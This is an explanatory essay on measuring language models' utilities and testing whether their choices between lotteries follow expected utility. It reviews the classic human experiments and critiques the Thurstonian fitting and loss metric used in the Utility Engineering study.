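# Testing whether language models' lottery choices follow from their utilities over sure outcomes

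## What it means for lottery choices to follow expected utility

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under risk. An agent that follows it assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome, and values a gamble at the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Economists and philosophers developed the theory with people in mind, but it applies to anything that makes choices, including a large language model prompted to pick between two options. To test a model against the theory, researchers ask it to choose between guaranteed outcomes, infer from its answers how much it values each one, and check whether it values gambles over those outcomes at the weighted average. How to interpret the result depends on what a utility is and when it makes sense to average utilities.

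### Preferences give a ranking

In this report, an outcome is a described state of affairs that the agent gets for certain, such as "You receive a kayak". A preference is a comparison in which the agent ranks one option above another or is indifferent between them. Most philosophers treat a preference as a judgement that explains a choice, while many economists treat it as just a pattern in the agent's choices.

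Decision theorists usually require preferences to be complete, meaning that the agent can compare any two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) points out that this is trivial if preference is just choice and the agent has to choose. It is much less obvious if preference is a judgement, since few people could say whether they would rather see two more people learn to read or two more people live to sixty. A questionnaire that accepts only "A" or "B" will always produce preferences that look complete, so researchers have to repeat the questions to tell a firm preference from a random answer.

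Transitivity requires that an agent who prefers C to B and B to A also prefers C to A. The usual defence is the money pump. Suppose someone prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. Starting with A, they will trade A for B, then B for C, and then pay a little to swap C for A. They now have A again but less money, and the cycle can repeat.

If preferences over a finite set of outcomes are complete and transitive, we can give each outcome a number so that preferred outcomes always get higher numbers. For example, a traveller might rank Amsterdam lowest, Bangkok in the middle and Cardiff highest (the encyclopedia entry uses the same three holidays). The numbers 0, 0.3 and 1 represent this ranking, and so do 0, 0.75 and 1, or any other numbers in the same order. Economists call such utilities ordinal because they represent only the order of the outcomes.

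The traveller now chooses between Bangkok for certain and a coin toss between Amsterdam and Cardiff. The toss has an expected utility of 0.5 under both sets of numbers. Bangkok's utility is 0.3 in the first set and 0.75 in the second, so a traveller who maximises expected utility would take the toss under the first set and Bangkok under the second. Both sets fit every choice the traveller would make between certain holidays, so their ranking alone doesn't determine whether the traveller would take the toss.

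### Lotteries give distances

A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, saw that lotteries could be used to measure how much better someone thinks one outcome is than another. If the traveller finds Bangkok for certain exactly as good as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, and we set Amsterdam's utility at 0 and Cardiff's at 1, then Bangkok's utility is 0.75. If the traveller would give up Bangkok for a small chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam, they must think Bangkok is hardly better than Amsterdam.

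This procedure takes for granted that the agent values lotteries at their average utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed which preferences justify the assumption. They stated four axioms, which apply to lotteries and also to sure outcomes, since a sure outcome is a lottery with a single prize:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: the comparisons contain no cycles.
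- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if the agent finds B at least as good as A, then it still does so after someone mixes each of them with the same chance of the same third prize.

Their theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function U over outcomes such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher value of

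U(L) = Σ p(o) · U(o),

where p(o) is the probability that lottery L gives to outcome o.

Continuity implies that every outcome between the best and the worst is exactly as good as some lottery between those two, and the chance of the best outcome in that lottery can serve as the outcome's utility. Independence implies that the agent does not mind if we replace an outcome inside a larger lottery with its matching best-or-worst lottery. Once we have replaced them all, only the best and the worst outcome remain as prizes, and the overall chance of the best one is the sum in the formula. This step assumes that the agent cares about overall probabilities and not about how many stages the lottery has. For example, a coin toss between Amsterdam and Bangkok becomes a 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 chance of Cardiff, so its utility is 0.375. The agent prefers a higher chance of the best outcome, and therefore ranks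 lotteries by the formula.

Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 and the coin toss between Amsterdam and Cardiff has a utility of 0.5, so the traveller should take Bangkok. Taking the toss would contradict their earlier answer that Bangkok was as good as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, because the toss gives only a 1/2 chance.

The 0 and 1 at the ends of the scale were arbitrary, like the choice of water's freezing and boiling points to anchor a thermometer. If we multiply every utility by 4 and add 1, the holidays sit at 1, 4 and 5. The toss is now worth 3, still below Bangkok, and the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is still three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. Only changes of zero and unit preserve all such comparisons. Cubing the original numbers, for example, keeps the ranking of the three holidays but moves Bangkok to about 0.42, below the toss at 0.5. Utilities that allow only a change of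 zero and unit are called cardinal, and on a cardinal scale we can meaningfully compare the sizes of gaps. The scale applies to only one agent, though, so a gap of 0.1 for one traveller need not be the same size, in any useful sense, as a gap of 0.1 for another.

Not everyone accepts the axioms as demands of reason. Continuity implies that some small enough risk of death is worth taking for $10. Many people recoil at that, although the same people would cross a road to pick up a $10 bill. Independence has a more stubborn problem, which the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a draw from 100 tickets decides the prize. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery with 33 tickets for $2,500, 66 tickets for $2,400 and one ticket for nothing. The same people often prefer 33 tickets for $2,500 to 34 tickets for $2,400, when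 the remaining tickets pay nothing. If they were maximising expected utility, the first preference would require

0.34 · U($2,400) > 0.33 · U($2,500) + 0.01 · U($0),

and the second would require the reverse. No utilities satisfy both. These people have nothing wrong with their ranking of sure outcomes, since they all like more money better than less. So an orderly ranking of what is certain can go together with choices between gambles that no utility function reproduces, and whether an agent follows expected utility is a matter for experiment.

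### Measuring utility in people

*An Experimental Measurement of Utility* (Mosteller and Nogee, 1951) reports the first experiment designed to derive a cardinal utility scale from actual decisions. The historian of economics Ivan Moscati reconstructs it in detail in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*. Ten Harvard undergraduates and five Massachusetts National Guardsmen played a form of poker dice for small sums of real money. A card showed a hand, such as 66431, and a prize. A subject who took the bet rolled five dice, won the prize for beating the hand, and otherwise lost 5 cents. The subjects knew the odds. For each hand, the experimenters varied the prize to find the amount at which a subject accepted the bet half the time, and they treated the subject as indifferent at that amount. They took this idea from the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone, who had noticed that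 people comparing the same two lights do not always give the same answer.

The arithmetic comes straight from the formula. Let refusing the bet have utility 0 and losing 5 cents have utility −1. At the point of indifference,

0 = p(lose) · (−1) + p(win) · U(prize),

so the utility of the prize equals p(lose) divided by p(win). For a hand that the dice beat 4.71% of the time, that is about 20. Seven hands gave seven points on each subject's curve. Mosteller and Nogee obtained curves for everyone except one undergraduate, whose choices were too erratic. The students tended to be cautious and the Guardsmen tended to seek risk.

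The next step resembles the language-model test. The experimenters used each person's curve to predict whether that person would accept more complicated bets, which involved two hands at once. By their own account, the predictions were "not so good as might be hoped", though they were in the right direction.

Davidson, Siegel and Suppes (1955), in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*, thought that Mosteller and Nogee's design could not settle the matter. They objected that nearly every choice was between gambling and not gambling, so any liking or distaste for gambling would distort the utility curve, and that the design had to assume people believe the stated odds. Their main objection was that there is little reason to call utilities a measurement until an experimenter has checked a fair sample of the observable choices implied by the distances between them.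 For example, suppose a procedure assigns four outcomes the utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3. If the distances are real, the agent should be indifferent between an even gamble on the first and last outcomes and an even gamble on the middle two, because both pairs add up to 3. The same standard applies to utilities fitted to a language model.

They built their own experiment around such checks, ran it in 1954 and published it as a book in 1957. They gave 19 male students $2 each to gamble with. Every gamble used a die with the nonsense syllable ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three. According to Moscati, they didn't use a coin because subjects in the pilot sessions often behaved as if heads were likelier than tails. If a subject considers both results of the throw equally likely and is indifferent between two gambles, the utilities of the two prizes in one gamble have the same sum as those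 in the other. The experimenters assigned a utility of −1 to losing 4 cents and +1 to winning 6 cents. They then looked for the loss that, in an even gamble with winning 6 cents, was as good as losing 4 cents for sure. That loss must have a utility of −3, since 1 − 3 = −1 − 1. They continued in this way to find amounts with utilities of +3, −5 and +5. Because they worked in whole cents, they could only find an upper and a lower bound for each amount.

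The theory made further predictions about the six evenly spaced amounts. For instance, winning 6 cents paired with the amount at −5 on the scale should balance losing 4 cents paired with the amount at −3. One failed check was enough to reject a subject's scale. Fifteen of the nineteen subjects passed. Of the other four, two disliked gambling with their pay, and two were tense and seemed aware that they were choosing erratically.

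The scales did not simply track amounts of money, since only 20 of the 60 intervals contained the amount that a person maximising average winnings would have given. The scales were also fairly stable. Davidson and colleagues measured eight subjects again after a few days or weeks, two of them twice, and the new bounds overlapped the old ones in 42 of 48 comparisons. One subject accounted for four of the six exceptions.

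This is good evidence that some people choose as expected utility theory requires in simple gambles for small amounts of money, but it does not show much about other choices. The method needs prizes that vary in small steps and have an obvious order, and most prizes other than money do not meet these requirements. When Davidson and Suppes tried gambles for classical records with seven music students in 1955, the students made so many intransitive choices that it was hard even to rank the records by preference.

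Both experiments derived utilities from choices about some gambles and used them to predict choices about others. The language-model test assumes more because it derives utilities from choices between sure outcomes, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't establish that these match the utilities gambles would reveal. A cardinal scale can be built without lotteries, as Franz Alt showed in 1936, but this requires more than a ranking. The students also won and lost real coins, whereas a language model doesn't receive the outcomes it chooses. In 1942 the economists Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman dismissed "conjectural responses to hypothetical stimuli" as a basis for measuring what people want.

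In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied this test to language models. They wrote 500 outcomes, ranging from the receipt of a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and collected the preferences of 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models. They presented pairs of options as observations about the state of the world, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", and told the model to respond with only "A" or "B". They used a Thurstonian statistical model to fit utilities to the answers, then compared the utilities of lotteries with the probability-weighted averages of their prizes' utilities. Their background section describes utility as unique up to monotonic transformations, which preserve the order of outcomes but not the distances between them. The property they tested, U(L) = Σ p(o) · U(o), can hold under one such transformation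 and fail under another, so the result depends on how the fitting procedure sets those distances.

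## Fitting utilities to outcomes that are certain

In the first half of the test, Mazeika and colleagues ask a model thousands of questions about pairs of sure outcomes and use the answers to assign each outcome a utility. They later assign utilities to lotteries using the same kind of question, so any weakness in this step also affects the rest of the test.

### One question, twenty answers

The 500 outcomes are short descriptions of things that might happen. Some are about the respondent ("You receive a horse", "You become a fry cook at McDonald's"). Others are tasks, such as spending three hours on an infographic about the history of mathematics. Others still are public events, from a 2% rise in American interest rates to a devastating asteroid impact.

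Each question labels two of these outcomes Option A and Option B and asks, in the wording quoted earlier, which one the model would prefer. The model answers ten times with the outcomes in one order and ten times with the order reversed. The researchers set the temperature to 1, so the model draws each answer at random from its own probabilities and can answer the same question differently. Suppose it picks a kayak over a horse nine times out of ten when the kayak is Option A, and seven times out of ten when the kayak is Option B. The choice frequency is then 16 out of 20, or 80%. These frequencies are the test's only evidence of how far apart the utilities are, since a ranking would show only that the model preferred the kayak.

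### From a frequency to a distance

Thurstone's idea, which Mosteller and Nogee also borrowed, was that people waver between things that seem close and rarely waver between things that seem far apart. A Thurstonian model makes this precise. It treats an option's utility as a random quantity, drawn afresh for each question from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The option with the higher draw wins. If the two draws are independent, their difference also follows a normal distribution, with mean μx − μy and variance σx² + σy². The probability of choosing x over y is the probability that this difference is above zero:

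P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The mean μ is the outcome's fitted utility, and σ reflects how erratic the choices involving that outcome are.

We can invert the formula to get a distance from the kayak's 80%. Φ(z) is 0.80 when z is about 0.84, so the kayak's utility is 0.84 × √(σx² + σy²) above the horse's. That distance is 0.60 if both outcomes have a σ of 0.5, and 0.30 if both have a σ of 0.25. A single frequency therefore gives the distance only as a multiple of the noise, so the program has to estimate the noise from comparisons with other outcomes.

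The distances between utilities must also add up. Suppose the model prefers the horse to $10 in 90% of answers, a z of 1.28. If the kayak is 0.84 units above the horse and all three outcomes have equal noise, the kayak should be 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 units above the $10, and the model should choose it 98% of the time. If the model chooses it only 85% of the time, the program must either fit the three distances inexactly or give some outcomes more noise than others. Davidson, Siegel and Suppes required a similar kind of check before anyone called utilities a measurement.

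Choice frequencies cannot fix the zero or the unit of the scale. If we add 5 to every μ, or double every μ and every σ, the formula predicts the same choices, so the programmer has to choose a convention. *Extracting Utility Functions from LLMs*, a blog post that reimplements the method, standardises the utilities during the fit to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and rescales the noise to match. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) uses the same rescaling to compare a model's preferences under different personas. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) instead fixes σ at 1 for every item and lets the answers determine how far the utilities spread out.

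Mazeika and colleagues say their utility scale runs from −3 to 3. If 500 utilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, nearly all fall in that range, so the utilities look standardised. The range alone doesn't prove that the released code standardises them.

The convention changes how strong a preference a given utility gap implies. With σ fixed at 1, a gap of 0.3 between two outcomes implies that the model chooses the better one 58% of the time. On a standardised scale, a decisive model might have a σ of 0.1, and the same gap would then imply 98%. An error of 0.3 in a lottery's utility would be trivial in the first case but serious in the second.

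### Choosing the pairs and checking the fit

Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, and asking about each pair 20 times would take about 2.5 million answers per model. Mazeika and colleagues ask about roughly 2N·log₂N pairs, where N is the number of outcomes. For 500 outcomes this comes to 8,965 pairs, or 7% of the total, and each outcome appears in about 36 of them on average. From the answers, they estimate a mean and a variance for each outcome, which makes 1,000 parameters.

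The program begins with random pairs, arranged so that every outcome appears in two of them, and fits a first set of utilities. From the pairs it hasn't asked about, it then selects those whose fitted utilities are close together (in the closest 10% of the remaining pairs) and whose outcomes have had few comparisons (in the lowest 20%). It asks about up to 500 of these, refits the utilities and repeats. If too few pairs qualify, it loosens the limits and fills any remaining places at random. Mazeika and colleagues found this more accurate than choosing the same number of pairs at random. It also helps measure the distances between utilities, because a model's choices are most likely to vary when the utilities are close. With fewer outcomes, researchers can ask about every pair. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) applied the utility-fitting method to 144 scenarios and asked about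 all 10,296 pairs ten times each.

To check the fit, Mazeika and colleagues set aside randomly chosen pairs and test whether the utilities predict the model's choices on them. They count a prediction as correct if the model more often chose the outcome with the higher fitted utility. They also report average confidence, which is the share of answers that chose the more common pick in each pair, averaged over all pairs. For comparison, they fit utilities to a simulated respondent that answers "A" or "B" at random.

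| | Held-out accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 90.3% |
| Random answers | 50.3% | 58.7% |

The random respondent's confidence is above 50% because 20 coin tosses rarely split evenly. On average, the more common side comes up in 58.8% of them, which almost exactly matches the table. GPT-4o's answers are clearly not random, and its accuracy would be very hard to reach if its preferences were cyclic. In the largest models, the chance that three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle was below 1%, compared with 25% if each of the three choices were a coin toss. Accuracy also rose with the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test that the study used as its measure of scale, with a correlation of 0.76.

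Other researchers have obtained similar fits. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for 28 combinations of model and subject area, with held-out accuracy above 85% in all of them.

These figures are good evidence that large models rank outcomes consistently, at least when they are asked in the same way. But many of the test pairs are easy, because two outcomes drawn at random from a ranking of 500 are on average 167 places apart. More importantly, this kind of accuracy depends only on the order of the utilities. We could cube every fitted utility, or replace it with its rank, and the accuracy would still be 92.0%. So it doesn't show whether the distances between utilities are right, and the lottery test depends on those distances.

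A better check would compare the predicted frequencies with the observed ones. *Extracting Utility Functions from LLMs* reports a score of this type, called log loss, which penalises confident mistakes. Predictions of a small Llama model's choices on unseen pairs scored 0.59, compared with 0.69 for guessing 50% every time. But the blogger asked about each pair only once, so the data contained no observed frequencies between 0 and 100%.

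### Unanimous answers leave the spacing open

Suppose a model picks x over y in all 20 answers. The formula never predicts exactly 100%, so moving x and y further apart always improves the fit, but the improvement soon becomes negligible. If the distance is 2 (in units of √(σx² + σy²)), the chance of 20 identical answers is 63%. At a distance of 3 it is 97%, and at 5 it is practically 100%. A very small distance is therefore unlikely, but the answers provide little evidence for choosing between 3, 5 and 50. If the model picks x in 16 of 20 answers instead, the estimate is much more precise: 0.84, with a standard error of about 0.3. Comparisons with other outcomes can reduce this error further.

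Pairs of outcomes with similar utilities can also determine the distance between utilities that are far apart if the pairs form a chain, like the one from the kayak through the horse to the $10. The model's choices must vary across repeated comparisons at every link. If it always chooses the horse over the $10, the distance from the kayak to the $10 has a lower limit but no clear upper one.

Suppose that, in the traveller example from the previous section, a model prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam 20 times out of 20. If σ is 0.05 for each city, the utilities 0, 0.3 and 1 predict each of these choices with a probability above 99.9%, and so do the utilities 0, 0.75 and 1. Held-out accuracy would be perfect either way, but the two sets imply different choices between Bangkok and the coin toss. Which set the program returns would depend on details such as its starting values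 and the number of steps it runs. In the blog post's code, for example, all utilities start close to zero and the program adjusts them 1,000 times.

So a model that becomes more decisive can end up with a clearer ranking but less certain distances. It is hard to judge how far this affects GPT-4o from its average confidence of 90.3%. Most pairs could have been near 90%, which would be good for measuring distances, or most could have been unanimous and the rest close to even. Mazeika and colleagues treat higher confidence as a sign of more complete preferences, which is reasonable as a claim about ranking. But the lottery test also depends on distances, so it needs a model that is consistent overall but whose choices between neighbouring outcomes still vary.

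### When a model always answers "A"

Some pairs tie because the model answers "A" every time in both orders, so each outcome wins ten times. Mazeika and colleagues found such order effects less often in larger models, but even the best models showed them. In the low-confidence pairs they examined, GPT-4o often favoured "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B".

They interpret this as indifference. A person with no preference who has to tick a box might always tick the first one, and a model might do something similar. Their example is a choice between a car and a sum of money. At $3,000, GPT-4o answers "A" whichever option comes first. At $10,000 or $1,000, it chooses according to the content, so it is not ignoring the options. As broader evidence, they report that held-out accuracy improves across a wide range of models when the fit averages over both orders, which turns "always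 A" into a 50% frequency. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) adds some support from a different set of choices, where position mattered mostly when the two options were close in utility.

This evidence shows that order effects occur mainly when preferences are weak, not that the preferences are absent. A constant pull towards one letter would also matter most in close pairs, and averaging would improve the fit in that case too, because the pull favours each outcome half the time. Suppose a model prefers x to y by 0.5 noise units, enough to choose x 69% of the time if position had no influence, and the pull towards "A" is worth 3 units. The model will then choose x almost always when x is Option A and less than 1% of the time when x is Option B. The average is 50.3%, so the program would give x and y almost the same utility despite the real difference between them.

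This is a problem especially for the distances, because close pairs provide most of the information about spacing. Trying more prices for the car could test the two readings. If GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders at $3,000 and at $4,000, it could not be exactly indifferent both times unless it was also indifferent between $3,000 and $4,000.

*When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) found the same ambiguity with Anthropic's Opus. On eight questions of taste, such as choosing a café name or a melody, the model's choices were almost even when averaged over the two orders, which could mean either that it was indifferent or that it favoured one position. Researchers can at least report the two orders separately. They can also vary the labels, as in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), where each pair of items gets two letters drawn at random from the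 alphabet. This prevents a preference for the letter "A" from affecting every question, although a model may still favour whichever item comes first.

### Changing the words

Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether the utilities stay similar under changes that should not matter. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, they translated the questions into six other languages, added typos and odd capitalisation, rephrased the question, and replaced "A" and "B" with labels such as "Red" and "Blue". They also placed the question after a long software-engineering task. The resulting sets of utilities correlated strongly with each other. Changing the temperature made almost no difference (the correlations were above 0.99), while the number of answers per question mattered somewhat more for GPT-4o.

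High correlations make it unlikely that the ranking is an accident of one prompt, but they are weaker evidence about the spacing between utilities. If we replace 500 utilities that follow a bell curve with evenly spaced numbers in the same order, the correlation between the old and new numbers is about 0.98, even though the gaps at the top and bottom of the scale have become much smaller relative to those in the middle. Many lotteries would have a different expected utility on the new scale.

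*When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* finds that wording can change how strongly a model prefers one option without disturbing the broader pattern. When 18 dilemmas were translated into English and given to eight models again, the choice probabilities moved by about 0.20 on average and between two and six of the 18 choices flipped, but the relations between the models' profiles stayed intact.

A larger change of wording had a larger effect. The blogger nostalgebraist used the released code to rerun one of the study's side experiments, in which models compare saving different numbers of people from terminal illness. The researchers use these choices to calculate how many lives from one country or religion have the same utility as one life from another. Nostalgebraist suspected that the models were treating the options as separate pieces of news, and rewrote each option to also state what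 would not happen. For example, an option to save 600 Christians now added that 500 Muslims would die. With this wording, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and between religions. Nostalgebraist concluded that the utilities were coherent within each wording and that some rankings might carry over between wordings, but that the sizes of the utilities did not.

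The change looks bigger in the exchange rates than on the utility scale. For each group, Mazeika and colleagues fit a curve of the form U = a·ln(N) + b, where N is the number of people saved. If two groups have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e^(Δb/a), where Δb is the difference between their values of b. Halving that difference would turn a rate of 10 to 1 into about 3 to 1. This would still be a large error in a lottery test, even though the order of the two groups would not change.

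Mazeika replied that the rewritten options describe different states of the world, so there was no reason to expect the same utilities. The original prompts ask about observations relative to an assumed baseline, and adding that the patients "would otherwise die" had made little difference to the size of the exchange rates. Mazeika agreed that the models have no single utility function, and reported that the exchange rates moved much closer to 1 to 1 when models could reason before answering.

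The reply is reasonable as a defence of the original measurements. It also means that each set of distances applies only to the way of asking that produced it. A lottery test can still work if the researchers use the same wording and amount of reasoning for lotteries and sure outcomes, rather than using utilities from one format to predict choices in another. The rerun covered only a narrow group of outcomes and two models, so it doesn't show how the 500 outcomes of the main experiment would behave.

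Nostalgebraist also noticed that the fit sometimes put $600,000 above $800,000, although the models seemed to order such pairs correctly when asked directly. Mazeika attributed this to noisy data and the limited number of pairs, and said that the dollar amounts often fell into the correct order when the models were asked about every pair. Mazeika recalled that utilities fitted to the usual sample of pairs had a correlation of 0.90 to 0.97 with those fitted to all pairs. A few swapped neighbours hardly matter in a ranking of 500 outcomes, but they would matter for a lottery between $600,000 and $800,000, because a swap would mean that the error in the difference between the two utilities is larger than the difference itself.

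## Placing lotteries on the utility scale and computing the error

Once the sure outcomes have utilities, the test compares two numbers for each lottery. The first is the utility implied by the model's own choices about the lottery, and the second is the probability-weighted average of the prizes' utilities. The two are equal if the model follows expected utility and the scale is right. Mazeika and colleagues call a lottery "standard" when the prompt states its probabilities, as in "50% chance of $100, 50% chance of $0".

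### Two numbers for one lottery

To get the lottery's own utility, the researchers treat its description as one more option. The model chooses between the lottery and other options, and the Thurstonian fit turns the choice frequencies into a mean, U(L), as it does for a kayak or a horse. The lottery's probabilities and prizes affect U(L) only through the model's answers.

The prediction comes from the fitted utilities of the prizes and the probabilities in the prompt. It is Σ p(o)·μ(o), where μ(o) is the fitted utility of prize o. The expected utility loss is the average distance between the two numbers over all K lotteries:

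Loss = (1/K) · Σ |U(L) − Σ p(o)·μ(o)|.

Each model gets one such score. A loss of zero means that every lottery's position on the utility scale equals its expected utility. The loss has no upper limit.

Suppose two outcomes have utilities of −1.2 and 0.4. A 50/50 lottery between them has a predicted utility of 0.5 × (−1.2) + 0.5 × 0.4 = −0.4. If the lottery's utility estimated from the model's choices is −0.1, the error is 0.3. If two other lotteries had errors of 0.1 and 0.5, the loss would be the mean of the three errors, 0.3.

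The subtraction only makes sense if both numbers are on the same scale. Its zero and unit are arbitrary. Suppose we multiply the utilities of all outcomes and lotteries by a positive number a, and then add b. The probabilities sum to 1, so b cancels:

|a·U(L) + b − Σ p(o)·(a·μ(o) + b)| = a · |U(L) − Σ p(o)·μ(o)|.

Moving the zero therefore leaves the loss unchanged, while doubling the unit doubles the loss without changing a single choice.

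If the lotteries had their own fit, with its own zero and unit, b would no longer cancel, and even a perfect expected-utility maximiser could have a large loss. Separate scales are common in this kind of work. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, for example, fits each combination of model and subject area separately and centres each fit on zero. If a policy and saving some animals both have a utility of 0, that means only that each is average within its own set.

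### What an error of 0.3 does to choices

The lottery in the example has a predicted utility of −0.4 and a fitted utility of −0.1. If the model is offered a choice between this lottery and a sure outcome with utility −0.3, expected utility predicts that it will usually take the sure outcome, because −0.3 is above the lottery's predicted utility. In fact it will usually take the lottery, because the lottery's fitted utility is above −0.3. If the sure outcome has utility 0.9 instead, that is above both of the lottery's utilities, so the prediction is right.

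The Thurstonian formula also gives the frequencies. If every option has a noise level σ of 0.5, they are:

| Utility of the sure alternative | Lottery's predicted share of choices | Lottery's share at its fitted utility |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 44% | 61% |
| 0.9 | 3% | 8% |

An error in the lottery's utility reverses the predicted choice only if the alternative lies between the predicted and fitted values. How often this happens depends on how the alternatives are distributed. If the sure outcomes follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, about 12% of them lie between −0.4 and −0.1. For a lottery near the top of the scale, with a predicted utility of 2.0 and a fitted utility of 2.3, only about 1% lie in between. The error is 0.3 in both cases, but it causes about ten times as many wrong predictions in the first.

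The loss can also be tiny when the predictions are poor. If an experimenter offered only alternatives whose utilities fell between a lottery's predicted and fitted utilities, every predicted choice would be wrong, however close those two utilities were.

The published score is a distance on the utility scale, not the share of lottery choices that expected utility predicts correctly. We cannot convert it into that share without knowing the alternatives in each choice. Mazeika and colleagues report held-out accuracy for choices between sure outcomes, but not for choices that involve lotteries.

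### Other ways to score the same answers

Choice accuracy would be the easiest score to understand. Researchers would pair lotteries with sure outcomes, predict that the model usually chooses the option with the higher utility, using Σ p(o)·μ(o) for the lottery and μ for the sure outcome, and count the correct predictions. The score would not depend on the unit of the scale, but it would depend heavily on how close the two options were in utility, so researchers would need to compare it with the accuracy for equally close pairs of sure outcomes. It would also not distinguish a choice that the model makes 51% of the time from one that it makes every time.

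Unlike choice accuracy, log-likelihood rewards accurate frequencies, because its average over the answers is log loss with the sign reversed. For example, with the sure outcome at 0.9, log-likelihood penalises a prediction of 3% when the true frequency is 8%, an error that choice accuracy does not detect.

Researchers could also use log-likelihood to test expected utility directly. They could fit the answers twice, once leaving each lottery's mean free and once fixing it at Σ p(o)·μ(o). If fixing the means did not worsen the predictions for held-out answers, expected utility would explain the lottery choices as well as unrestricted utilities do. This seems a better test than the published one because it measures error in predicting the model's choices. It would still rely on the fitted noise levels and the assumption of a normal distribution.

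The absolute value in the loss removes the direction of each error, which can be informative. Here are three invented models with the same loss:

| Predicted utility of lottery | Cautious model | Compressed model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | −1.30 | −0.55 | −0.70 |
| −0.4 | −0.70 | −0.25 | −0.70 |
| 0.2 | −0.10 | 0.05 | −0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 1.10 |
| **Loss** | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
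| **Mean signed error** | −0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| **Slope** | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The cautious model values every lottery 0.3 below the probability-weighted average utility of its prizes, so its mean signed error, the average of U(L) − Σ p(o)·μ(o), is −0.3. A negative error means the model avoids gambles more than its fitted utilities imply, and a positive error means it seeks them more than those utilities imply.

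This is a narrower sense of risk aversion than the everyday one. Suppose $0 has a utility of −1, $50 has −0.3 and $100 has 0. A coin toss between $0 and $100 has an expected utility of −0.5, so an expected-utility maximiser takes the sure $50. The signed error is zero because the utilities of the three amounts already account for this choice, even though most people would call it cautious.

The compressed model rates bad lotteries too high and good ones too low, and these errors cancel when the signed errors are averaged. The slope of a line fitted to U(L) against the predicted utility reveals them. A slope of 0.5 means that U(L) rises by only 0.5 when the predicted utility rises by 1. The correlation between the two is still perfect, so a high correlation would not establish the expected-utility property. Noise in the prizes' utilities also flattens the slope, so researchers would need to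 correct for it before attributing a low slope to the model.

The erratic model's errors have no consistent direction and may be only sampling noise. It gives the same utility to two lotteries that should be 0.6 apart. A researcher who saw only the loss could not tell this model from the other two.

We can also compute the probability of the better prize at which the lottery's expected utility would equal its fitted utility. In the earlier example, the lottery is 1.1 above the worse prize, and the prizes are 1.6 apart. Since 1.1/1.6 is about 0.69, the model values a 50% chance of the better prize as if it were a 69% chance. This probability doesn't depend on the scale's zero or unit, but it becomes unreliable when the two prizes have almost the same utility, because we are then dividing by a number close to zero.

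Another check uses only the order of the utilities. If a model prefers $100 to nothing, a 60% chance of $100 should have a higher utility than a 50% chance. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* includes a similar check for sure outcomes, where saving more members of the same group should have a higher utility. A model could pass the lottery check and still have a large expected utility loss, but a failure would suggest that the model misread the probabilities or that the fit was poor.

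### What the researchers report about the lotteries

Mazeika and colleagues describe the standard lotteries very briefly. Neither the main text nor the appendices report:

- how many lotteries there were
- which outcomes served as prizes, or how many prizes each lottery had
- which probabilities they used, apart from the 50/50 example
- which alternatives the model compared with the lotteries, and how many times
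- whether they fitted the lotteries and the sure outcomes together.

The paper gives more detail about some of its other experiments. Its test of whether models value things as means to an end uses 20 scenarios with four states each, and its test of patience uses delays of 1 to 60 months. The paper's required NeurIPS checklist states that the paper discloses everything needed to reproduce its main results, but it doesn't do so for the lotteries. Anyone repeating the lottery test would have to look for its design in the linked repository of code and data.

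Using more lotteries makes the average more precise. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of the loss is about 0.07 with 20 lotteries and 0.01 with 500. Researchers could also estimate the uncertainty by resampling. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* does this for its preference measures, drawing 1,000 resamples of the items and refitting the utilities each time. It uses the same resamples for the models it compares, which would also make sense for lotteries.

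The choice of prizes and probabilities matters even more. As long as a 50/50 lottery's fitted utility lies between the utilities of its two prizes, the error cannot exceed half the distance between them. The largest possible error is 2 for prizes at −2 and 2, but only 0.1 for prizes at 0.3 and 0.5, where a model could ignore the probabilities and still score well. Lopsided probabilities also make the test easier. If one prize has a 95% chance, a model that ignores the other prize misses by only 5% of the distance between their utilities. Using the same lotteries for every model would make the comparison fairer, but the distances between the prizes' utilities would still differ from model to model.

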